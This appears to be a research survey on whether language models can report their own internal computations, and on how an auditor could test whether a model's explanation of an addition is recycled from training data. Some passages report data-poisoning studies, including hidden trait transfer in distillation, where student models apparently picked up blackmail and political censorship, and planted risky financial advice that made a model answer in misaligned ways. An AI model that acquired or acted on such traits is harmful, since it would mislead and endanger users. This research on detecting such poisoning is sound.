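Belinda Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can learn to describe more complex facts about their internals. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, they used existing interpretability methods to find the right answers, then trained models to give those answers in words. There were three tasks:

- **Describing features.** The model receives a direction in its activations, inserted as if it were a word, and describes what activates it. For a direction that responds to Tokyo, NYC and Paris, a good answer would be "city names".
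- **Predicting the effect of a swap.** The researchers process "Paris is the capital of" but replace some of the activations with those from "Rome is the capital of". The model predicts whether the next word will change, and to what.
- **Predicting the effect of a hint.** A multiple-choice question includes a line such as "Hint: B". The model predicts whether its answer would change without the hint, and to what.

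They hypothesize that a model trained to explain its own internals will do so more accurately than a different model trained to explain the same internals. The table shows how often each of three explainers gave exactly the right answer about Qwen3-8B.

| Task | Qwen3-8B, trained | Llama-3.1-8B, trained | Qwen3-8B, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of a swap | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |
| Effect of a hint | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |

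Qwen is clearly better than Llama at explaining Qwen, but Llama's score on swaps shows that another model can learn to give most of the same answers.

On the feature task, Llama-3.1-8B shared its advantage with two close relatives. It scored 76.2 out of 100 for describing its own features, while Llama-3-8B and the instruction-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B scored 77.0 and 77.1 for describing the same features. Qwen3-8B scored 70.3, and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored only 63.9. The 70B model's score rose to 74.1 when the researchers first trained a layer to translate Llama-3.1-8B's activations into those of the larger model.

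This fits an objection by Singh and colleagues, who say that the advantage "follows from the architecture". A model already computes with its own representations, whereas another model has to learn to translate them. The advantage therefore doesn't necessarily show that the model is introspecting.

The objection works well for features, and perhaps for swaps, because the explainer receives activations in both tasks. It works less well for hints, where the explainer receives only text and has no activations to translate. Yet Qwen's advantage over Llama is largest on hints, at 25 percentage points.

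A simpler explanation for the result with hints is that Qwen works out what it would answer without the hint by answering the question again. Singh and colleagues raise this possibility, which they call self-simulation, for earlier experiments in which models predicted their own behaviour. Self-simulation would count as privileged access, because Llama can't answer as Qwen would, but it wouldn't require any record of how Qwen reached its first answer.

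When Claude adds two numbers, predicting its answer by working it out is much easier than describing the method it used. If Claude added 36 and 59 again, it would get 95 again, but that wouldn't tell it whether it had carried a 1.

Qwen scored low before the training, predicting that removing the hint would change its answer only 8.6 percent of the time, although the researchers had chosen questions so that removing it changed the answer about half the time. The training therefore shows what models can learn to report, not how an ordinary chatbot explains itself when a user asks. The trained models were also not strictly describing themselves, because Belinda Li and colleagues scored them on the internals of the original model, from before the training.

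There is some evidence of self-knowledge without such training. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) gave ordinary models tasks such as predicting a particular word of their own future reply. On average, the models predicted their own behaviour better than other models predicted it (p = 0.021).

Naphade and colleagues also showed how this could arise. They trained Qwen3-8B to begin its replies to certain prompts with arbitrary words. The model became better at answering questions such as "What will my first word likely be?", which it had not been trained to answer. Ordinary training on outputs can therefore also improve a model's ability to predict its own outputs.

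### Explanations that depart from their training text

The experiment by Guo and colleagues is stronger evidence against pure imitation. Qwen3-8B learned from fixed statements about its old behaviour, but when these conflicted with its new behaviour, its own statements usually fitted the new behaviour. The researchers wrote all the training statements, so they didn't need attribution to find out what the model had learned to say about itself.

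Suppose that before training, Qwen answers A to a question with a hint and B without it. Qwen is then trained to say that removing the hint would change its answer from A to B. During this training, its behaviour shifts so that it answers B in both cases. A model that only imitated the training statement would still say that its answer would change, but Qwen usually described its current behaviour instead. General pretraining text is an unlikely source for such corrections, since no web page describes how this version of Qwen responds to that hint.

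The training minimised

(error in reproducing the statements) + λ × (change from the original behaviour)

where λ controls how strongly the training discourages changes in behaviour. The effect appeared once λ reached about 0.005. Guo and colleagues suspected that what mattered was whether the statements remained mostly true of the model as it changed. To test this, they rewrote the statements throughout training so that a chosen share of them matched the model's current behaviour. The effect appeared when at least 70 percent matched. At 60 percent or less, the model became poor at describing both its current and its original behaviour.

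Guo and colleagues replaced the training statements about Qwen with statements about Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which were right about Qwen only 53 percent of the time. Qwen still described its own behaviour better than Llama's, though its accuracy fell from 88 to 69 percent. This is a mixed case in the earlier four-way table, because both the training text and the model's own behaviour affected its descriptions.

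The ability also extended to new behaviour. Guo and colleagues trained Qwen to answer nonsense questions full of invented words, but gave it no statements about how it answered them. Qwen was then 90.5 percent accurate at describing how hints affected these answers, and 79.8 percent accurate on nonsense questions it had never seen. A version without the nonsense training described this behaviour with only chance accuracy.

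Finally, Guo and colleagues changed the model's computation directly. They chose pairs of questions that contained the same hint but where the model responded to it differently, and copied activations from one question to the other, one layer and position at a time. They measured how much each swap changed the model's answer and its statement about that answer. The two effects were closely correlated across layers and positions (0.89). A model trained without the penalty on changed behaviour did not show the main effect, and its correlation was 0.53.

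Changing the computation changed the explanation in the same direction, which would not happen if the explanation were purely recycled from training data. Guo and colleagues call their results evidence for a "potentially stronger version of privileged access" than earlier studies had shown. The results partly answer the argument from architecture, because a model wouldn't contradict the statements it had learned from merely because it had easier access to its own representations.

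However, the model could still be simulating itself, by predicting how it would answer the question. The prompt for the explanation contained the original question, so changing how the model processed that question could have affected both a new answer and the model's prediction of that answer. The experiment shows that answering and explaining share internal mechanisms, but not that the model can access how it reached an earlier answer.

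The results may also not extend far beyond hints and similar cues. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied a wider range of behaviour. In one example, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 replies, apparently because the names "max" and "min" suggested a range. When the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

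Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict how such edits would affect their own behaviour. The models improved, including on kinds of question they had not been trained on, but this doesn't show that they had privileged access, and Karvonen and colleagues don't claim that it does. They note that an earlier training method improved results by 35 percentage points on questions with hints, but by only 2 on more general questions. Training models to give open-ended explanations had weaker and mixed results, which is discouraging because questions like "how did you get that?" need such an explanation rather than a yes or no.

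### Other models may add in other ways

Even if a model's explanations depend on its computation, a researcher has to know that computation to judge whether the explanations are accurate. Lindsey and colleagues found two pathways that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to compute 36+59, but other models may add differently.

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found separate circuits for the units, tens and hundreds in Llama 3 and OLMo 2. These models treat a number such as 347 as a single token, so nothing about the input forces them to work digit by digit. The researchers looked for neurons whose activity depended on the digits in one column, then swapped the activity of those neurons between two sums. For example:

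- The original sum is 347 + 231 = 578.
- The other sum is 261 + 512 = 773.
- Copying only the units circuit from the other sum should change the answer from 578 to 573.

In Llama 3 8B, such swaps produced exactly the predicted answer in 51 percent of additions for the units digit, 33 percent for the tens and 68.5 percent for the hundreds. In the 70-billion-parameter version, the rates were only 15 to 33.5 percent. The circuits are also broad, and in Llama 3 8B they included an average of about 60 percent of the neurons in the layers studied. Still, the swaps mostly affected only the intended digit.

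This looks more like the school method than Claude's rough estimate does, but the circuits work in parallel rather than from right to left. The main experiments also avoided sums that require carrying. In a separate test, Baeumel and colleagues copied the units circuit from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 makes 12, into 347 + 231. If that circuit also passed on the carry, the answer should have become 582. The swap mainly favoured 572, which has the new units digit but no carry. Carrying therefore probably happens elsewhere in the model, if it happens as a separate step.

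The same explanation would therefore be true to different degrees for the two models.

| Claim | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| "I added the ones" | Matches the last-digit pathway | Matches the units circuit |
| "I added the tens" | No exact match found, only a rough estimate of the total | Matches the tens circuit |
| "I carried the 1" | No match found | Unknown, but the units circuit does not seem to do it |

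Gemma 2 9B writes numbers one digit at a time, starting with the hundreds. Just before it wrote the first digit, Baeumel and colleagues found a large circuit for the hundreds, a smaller one for the tens and none for the units. An explanation from Gemma that described starting with the units would probably be wrong about the order, even if the model did add column by column.

Some of these differences may come from the methods. Lindsey and colleagues traced features in a replacement model, while Baeumel and colleagues grouped neurons by the digits they responded to. One neuron in Llama's hundreds circuit responds when the answer is between 900 and 999, which could also look like part of a rough estimate. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that simple rules like this, which other researchers took to be the models' whole method, may be parts of the digit circuits.

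The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* finds evidence that some circuits recur across models, but warns that even a complete understanding of one model may not apply to others. Training-data attribution can't show whether it does. If Claude and Llama both wrote "I added the ones and then the tens", a trace might lead to the same textbooks, although the sentence would describe Llama's method more accurately. To call an explanation recycled, we therefore need to know how the model that gave it reached its answer. The pathways in Claude 3.5 Haiku are only a guide to what to look for in a newer Claude model.

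## Using attribution to audit explanations

OLMo 2 would be a good model to audit because Baeumel and colleagues have already found some of the circuits it uses to add, and its developers publish its training data. Suppose an auditor asks it to add 36 and 59. It answers 95 and explains that it added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The auditor wants to know whether this explanation is recycled from its training data.

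### The audit, step by step

The procedure below is a proposal. Researchers have tried most of its parts separately, but nobody has published an audit that combines them.

1. Find out how the model added, working back from the 95 without using the explanation.
2. Split the explanation into separate claims, and write a rival for each doubtful claim that fits the mechanism.
3. Choose the groups of documents, the attribution methods and the tests before seeing any scores.
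4. Search the pretraining and post-training data separately for candidate documents.
5. Compute the influence contrast between the actual claim and its rival for each group of documents.
6. Train a small model without the lessons on carrying, or make the original model unlearn them. Check whether the explanation changes while the addition stays the same.
7. Change the computation while keeping the question and the answer the same, and check whether the explanation changes.

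The auditor needs to know the model's mechanism before writing a sensible rival explanation. Baeumel and colleagues found parallel circuits mostly in sums without carrying, so the auditor would have to find out how OLMo 2 handles the extra ten in sums with carrying. If the model doesn't pass a 1 from the ones to the tens, a suitable rival would be "I worked out the ones and the tens at the same time". If it does, the model's explanation is accurate but could still be recycled from its training data, and the rival should describe a familiar method that the model doesn't use.

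The auditor would need at least four groups of documents:

- lessons that teach carrying
- equally patient lessons on other ways to add, such as counting up in tens
- bare sums, and program code that adds numbers
- dialogues in which an assistant describes how it works

A keyword search favours arithmetic lessons, so the auditor should also score a random sample of documents. Schoenegger and Roth advise that a low-compute method used to shortlist documents should come from the same family as the more accurate method that follows. By that advice, BM25 is a poor way to choose candidates for EK-FAC.

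The auditor may not need a shortlist for post-training data. Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, computed EK-FAC scores for about 25,000 post-training examples with a 7-billion-parameter model in about two hours on eight H200 processors. If the time grows in proportion to the number of examples, scoring all 939,344 of OLMo 2's example dialogues would take about three days. Pretraining data is far too large for this, so the auditor would have to score a sample.

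### Changing the lessons

Retraining OLMo 2 from scratch would cost too much for most auditors, but they could train three much smaller models. One would train on all the data, another on everything except passages that explain carrying, and a third on everything except an equal amount of random text. All three datasets would keep the sums that appear without explanations. The models would also need to learn to answer "how did you get that?", which the auditor could teach using the same dialogues for all three, about tasks other than arithmetic.

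With invented numbers, a clear result might look like this.

| Training data | Correct sums | Explanations that mention carrying |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 98% | 96% |
| Without random text | 98% | 94% |
| Without lessons on carrying | 97% | 40% |

Removing the lessons from the training data lowers the share of explanations that mention carrying by 54 percentage points more than removing random text does, and the model still adds almost as well as before. Similar accuracy isn't quite enough to show that the model adds the same way, because it could have learned a new method. The auditor would have to repeat the circuit tests on each model to check.

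One training run of each kind is also too few. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) trained models to continue lists of random numbers, using influence scores to choose some numbers for the training to ignore. This changed which animal the models named as their favourite. The most effective numbers to ignore differed between models, and even between runs of the same recipe with a different random seed or data order. An auditor who trained only one model without the lessons might therefore see an effect that another seed would not reproduce. The experiment also shows that influential training data can look unrelated to the behaviour it affects.

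The auditor can perform unlearning on OLMo 2 itself, so they don't have to assume that a small model behaves like a large one. But unlearning may damage related abilities. To help separate the loss of carrying from general damage to arithmetic, the auditor could make another copy of the model unlearn lessons on a different method of adding.

### Changing the sum

The auditor also has to change the computation without changing the visible text. One way, which nobody seems to have tried, would be to use the sum 41+54, which also equals 95 but needs no carrying because 1 and 4 make only 5.

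The auditor would record the model's activations at the last position before it answers 41+54, which needs no carrying, then copy them into the same position for 36+59. The model should still answer 95. The auditor would then ask how it got the answer. If the model bases its explanation on the question and what it learned from textbooks, the explanation would still include carrying the 1, because the question still shows 36 and 59. Carrying should come up less often if the explanation draws on a record of the model's earlier computation.

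If the explanation stays the same, the swap may not have affected the addition. To check, the auditor could copy activations from 41+55, which should change the answer to 96. Even if the answer changes, the swap may leave other traces of the original computation, such as at the positions of the two numbers. The auditor should therefore try several layers and positions before concluding that the explanation doesn't depend on the computation.

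### Controls for the trace

If the influence contrast points to lessons on carrying, the model might be answering "How did you add this?" as though the user had asked "How does one add this?" To test this, the auditor can run the trace for both questions with the same pair of replies, such as "By adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens" and "By working out the ones and the tens at the same time". Both replies fit both questions, so any difference between the traces has to come from the question.

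If the same groups have about the same influence in both cases, the model probably draws on general knowledge of addition whether or not the user asks about the model itself. That would support recycling if the circuit tests had shown no carry, but it would be weak evidence if they had shown one, because a true report would draw on the same lessons. If dialogues about how the assistant works influence only the answer to "How did you add this?", the auditor should read those dialogues, because post-training may have taught the model a particular way to describe itself.

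The auditor should also repeat the trace with different kinds of methods, since a second gradient method would add less evidence. Naming the methods in advance and publishing all the results, even if they disagree, would guard against the selective reporting that Schoenegger and Roth warned about in November 2026.

A final control is to plant an explanation with a known source. The auditor could train a copy of the model on a few hundred dialogues in which the assistant says it added by counting back from 100, then trace that explanation. If the method can't find the planted dialogues, its failure to find a source for "carried the 1" is little evidence that the training data doesn't contain one.

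Rosser and Lee ran a similar check on their methods. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. Training on this mixture makes a model give misaligned answers to questions unrelated to finance. They then used each method to choose 6,000 documents to remove, and retrained the model.

| How they chose the documents | Share of the financial advice removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
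|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 18.7% |
| At random | 50% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 71% | 12.2% |
| Similarity of activations | 68% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76% | 2.7% |
| A language model that read each document | 97% | 0% |

EK-FAC found most of the responsible documents, but removing them worked only slightly better than removing documents at random. The methods that need less compute all did better. This is a good reason not to rely on EK-FAC alone, although the other methods had an easy task, since a reader can recognise risky financial advice.

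### When removing the sources changes nothing

Rosser and Lee's main experiment was less encouraging. They took OLMo 3 7B after mid-training, the stage between pretraining and post-training, and trained it on 1 percent of its post-training data. They then tried to remove seven behaviours, such as using bold text, presenting both sides of an argument and telling users that their feelings are valid. For each behaviour, they removed the 10 or 25 percent of documents that a method ranked highest and retrained the model. This worked no better than removing random documents for most behaviours, with refusal the main exception.

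Only about 0.2 percent of the documents contained wording like "your feelings are valid". Removing 10 percent of the data didn't make the model use such wording less often, regardless of how the documents were selected. Training only on coding problems also produced most of these behaviours, though some were weaker and refusal did not increase.

Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned to play an assistant in mid-training, and that almost any post-training elicits the whole character. *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* considers a similar possibility for Google's Gemini, in which pretraining instills a trait so firmly that any later example dialogues would elicit it. Neither explanation is certain. Rosser and Lee's post-training updated only a small set of added parameters, and filtering might have a different effect when all the model's parameters are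 trained.

OLMo 2 could easily have learned during pretraining to explain sums like a teacher, saying that it carried the 1. Removing every post-training dialogue about addition might then change nothing, even if the explanation was entirely recycled from training data. So if a model still gives an explanation after its suspected sources are removed, that does not show that the explanation reports the model's computation. The auditor may have removed too few documents, or removed them from the wrong stage of training.

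The sources may also be hard to recognise. Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, in *GhostBusters* (November 2026), write that simple methods, such as asking a language model to judge each document, can work well when the behaviour is obvious from the documents. Attribution is much harder when the signal is subtle and spread across the whole dataset. This can happen in distillation, where developers train a student model on a teacher model's responses. *GhostBusters* cites work by Conmy in which students picked up negative emotion, blackmail and political censorship from their teachers, and could do so even after researchers filtered out documents that obviously showed the trait.

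Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) describes a similar result, in which one model seems to pass on a preference for owls to another. In *GhostBusters*, Rosser and colleagues use datasets from a poisoned teacher and a clean one as a test, and present GradDiff, a method that can identify the poisoned trait without supervision.

An auditor can search the training data for the phrase "carried the 1", but a model's tendency to answer questions about its own workings with a textbook method may be harder to find. If OLMo 2 picked up that tendency from another model's responses, it might be present in thousands of dialogues about cooking or grammar that never mention a sum. Deleting the arithmetic lessons could remove the words "carried the 1" but leave the tendency, so the model might start to describe another textbook method that it doesn't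 use. The auditor should look for such descriptions as well as count mentions of carrying.

Testing documents one group at a time can also mislead, because a group's effect can depend on the rest of the dataset. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, found that the same training examples can have little effect in one dataset and a harmful effect in another.

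### Rewriting the sources

An auditor can also rewrite the influential documents to change what the model learns from them. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, compared this with the usual approach of removing documents or giving them more weight. They studied abstention, where a model declines to answer a question that has no reliable answer, such as when AI will take over the world.

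Luo and colleagues used four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. For each model, they used EK-FAC to rank the post-training examples by their influence on abstention and selected the top or bottom 2.5 percent. They retrained the model after deleting these examples, doubling their weight or rewriting their responses. When rewriting, they kept the instructions the same and replaced the responses either with ones declining to answer or with answers where the model should have declined. As a control, they made the same changes to randomly chosen examples.

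Deleting or doubling the examples selected by influence score had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction, and using other weights didn't help. Rewriting the responses to decline made the models abstain more, and rewriting them to answer made the models abstain less. These effects were larger and lasted longer than those of rewriting random examples. This suggests that the influence scores were useful for choosing which examples to rewrite, even though they failed to predict the effects of deletion.

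Rosser and Lee removed the bold formatting from their training documents, but the retrained model used bold in as many of its answers as before. Their edit may have failed where Luo and colleagues' succeeded because it only removed something, without giving the model something different to learn. An auditor would therefore do better to replace lessons on carrying with lessons on counting up in tens than to delete the word "carry".

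Rewriting the textbooks is close to the test the audit needs, because it shows whether the model's explanation changes when they teach another method. If the model then says it counted up in tens but adds through the same circuits as before, its new explanation depends on the text. But this doesn't prove that the old explanation came from the old lessons. Luo and colleagues similarly warn that rewriting doesn't test the effect that an influence score predicts.

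The test would be fairer if the auditor rewrote only general lessons, in which a teacher explains how pupils can add. Rewriting dialogues so that the assistant said "I counted up in tens" would directly teach the model to make that claim, and even a model that could report its own method might learn to say something false.

In preference training, an auditor can swap the labels on pairs of answers instead of rewriting them, so that the model learns to prefer the answer developers wanted it to avoid. Goodfire's *Probe based data attribution* describes swapping the labels on the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs in OLMo 2's preference data. OLMo 2's developers had published copies of the model from between the stages of post-training, so the researchers could repeat the preference training alone. An auditor could do the same with pairs whose preferred answer explains a calculation in the voice of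 a teacher.

### Who has the training data

Only the developer of a closed model such as Claude can carry out every part of this audit on it. Outsiders can do so for OLMo and a few other models with public training data. The developers of many other models, including Llama, release the weights but not the training data. Outsiders can still trace circuits and swap activations in those models.

The auditor could also use a public collection of web pages to compute influence scores for a downloadable model. The scores would suggest which documents resemble those the model learned from, but they couldn't establish where the model learned its explanation.

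The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to publish a summary of their training content. In the European Commission's July 2025 template, companies name the large public datasets they used and describe private ones in general terms. For scraped web pages, they list the top 10 percent of domains by the amount of content taken, though small companies can give a shorter list. They also identify the AI models that generated any synthetic training data.

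This is far too little for attribution, which needs the text of the documents. The summary could show that a developer had scraped a homework forum, but not which pages it kept, or whether any of them explained carrying. Developers don't have to publish their post-training dialogues, which may be the most important source of a model's statements about itself. The information about synthetic data is more useful, because an auditor could learn from it that an explanation may have come from another chatbot.

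A developer could run the trace for an outside auditor without publishing the training data. The auditor would supply the prompt, the two rival claims, the groups and the methods, and the developer would return the scores and a sample of the documents in each group. The auditor could also ask the developer to include a planted explanation. The auditor would still have to trust the developer, which has an interest in the result, to have searched all of the data.

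### Tests that need no training data

Counterfactual prompts are much cheaper. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, tested whether models correctly say when their answer depended on information in the prompt, such as a user's suggestion. If a user suggests that 36+59 is 85 and the model agrees, the researchers ask again four times without the suggestion. If the model answers 85 at most once, the suggestion was influential. If it answers 85 at least three times, it was not. (They leave out cases in between.)

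Eleven frontier models did poorly at identifying which suggestions had influenced them. Nine credited influential suggestions only 1 to 31 percent of the time. GPT-5.5 credited 55 percent of the influential suggestions, but also 23 percent of those that had made no difference. No model scored above 0.66 on balanced accuracy, which is the average of the success rates on influential and non-influential suggestions. Guessing would score 0.50.

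Zhou and colleagues then used a method called CREDIT to train each of four open models on its own responses, with only the last line changed to state correctly what the answer had relied on. Balanced accuracy for Qwen3-8B rose from 0.49 to 0.86. The model was still wrong in about one case in six, mostly because it failed to distinguish agreeing with a suggestion from depending on it. When a model was instead trained to state the influence in its reasoning, the reasoning scored 0.74 but the final answer still scored 0.50, so an auditor should check the text that users see.

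CREDIT also shows that a statement can come from training text and still be true. The training examples supply a stock sentence for influential suggestions, "I would not have given this answer without it", so a perfect trace of that sentence would lead to those examples. Yet the trained model's choice of when to use the sentence usually matches its behaviour.

However, the test can't show how a model added two numbers. OLMo 2 would presumably answer 95 with or without a user's suggestion of 95, and the test would correctly find that the suggestion made no difference. The model could still have carried digits, estimated the sum or remembered it. Zhou and colleagues say their measure covers dependence on information, not how the model uses it internally, and they don't claim that the trained models introspect.

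Karvonen and colleagues look for causes that nobody planted. Their system, CHIVE, runs a model on thousands of real user prompts, and an AI agent picks out surprising behaviour and edits the prompts until it finds the cause. They used it to find that parameter names made Gemma misread a function. An auditor could use the same approach to find which features of a question make a model claim that it carried a digit. If OLMo 2 claimed to have carried whenever the user wrote the numbers in columns, even in sums with nothing to carry, its explanation would depend more on layout than on arithmetic.

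Karvonen and colleagues also trained Llama on data about Qwen's behaviour, and it predicted Qwen as well as Qwen predicted itself after the same training. This contrasts with Belinda Li and colleagues' results on hints for the same pair of models, and nobody has explained the difference.

### Explanations that predict well

Another test that needs no training data is whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, gave three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters a passage and a question about it. GPT-5-mini then predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage, with and without seeing an explanation of the first answer.

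Explanations that the models wrote after answering raised the share of exact predictions by only 3 to 4 percentage points, while step-by-step reasoning written before the answer raised it by 18 to 24 points. The larger gain doesn't necessarily show that the reasoning reveals how the model works, because Llama's reasoning also helped Hong and Roth predict the *other* models' answers. It raised the share of exact predictions by an average of 18.2 points for those models, compared with 24.0 for Llama itself.

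Most of the benefit came from information about the passage, which would help predict any competent reader's answers. In one case, Llama's reasoning helped because it included the fact that the passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine. The remaining 6 points may reflect something specific to Llama, which fits Mayne and colleagues' finding that a model's own explanations help more than those of other models. But even those 6 points could come from explanations that describe Llama's habits and not how it reached a particular answer.

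Karvonen and colleagues found that the value of an explanation also depends on which model uses it to make predictions. Explanations from their trained models helped weaker models predict behaviour but made stronger models less accurate. An auditor who tested explanations only on a weak predictor could therefore overestimate their value.

A recycled explanation can predict a model's answers very well even if it doesn't describe how the model computes them. For example, "I added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens" correctly predicts that the model will answer 75 to 27+48, because the school method and the model both give the right answer, whether or not the model carries the 1.

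Mistakes would be more informative. A model that carried but sometimes forgot the 1 would occasionally answer 85 instead of 95 to 36+59. A model that combined a rough estimate with the correct last digit could answer either 85 or 105. Many answers that were 10 too high would therefore be evidence against the explanation that the model carries the 1. Current models rarely get such short sums wrong, so an auditor would have to use longer ones, and a model might add those differently.

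### What an auditor may report

Each finding should cover one claim and be reported with the model tested, because a result from a small retrained model is only indirect evidence about a large one.

| Evidence | What the auditor may report |
|---|---|
| The words appear in the training data | The model could have learned this wording there |
| Lessons on carrying have a higher influence contrast than similar lessons, under methods from several families | These lessons probably make the model more likely to say that it carried |
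| Circuit tests find a different method | The claim is probably unfaithful, but its source is unknown |
| Without the lessons, the model adds as before but stops claiming that it carried | The claim depends on the lessons |
| The computation changes but the claim does not | The claim does not depend on the parts of the computation that changed |
| The claim changes with the lessons but not with the computation | The claim is recycled |
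| The claim changes with the computation, while the question and answer stay the same | The claim depends at least partly on the computation |
| Removing a suggestion from the prompt changes the answer | The answer depended on the suggestion |
| The explanation improves predictions | The explanation is useful for predicting this model |

A claim that depends on the computation can still be wrong, so the auditor must also run the circuit tests before calling it faithful. If the auditor traces a claim and finds no source, or removes the lessons and sees no effect, they should report the test as inconclusive unless they had found and removed a planted explanation with the same method.
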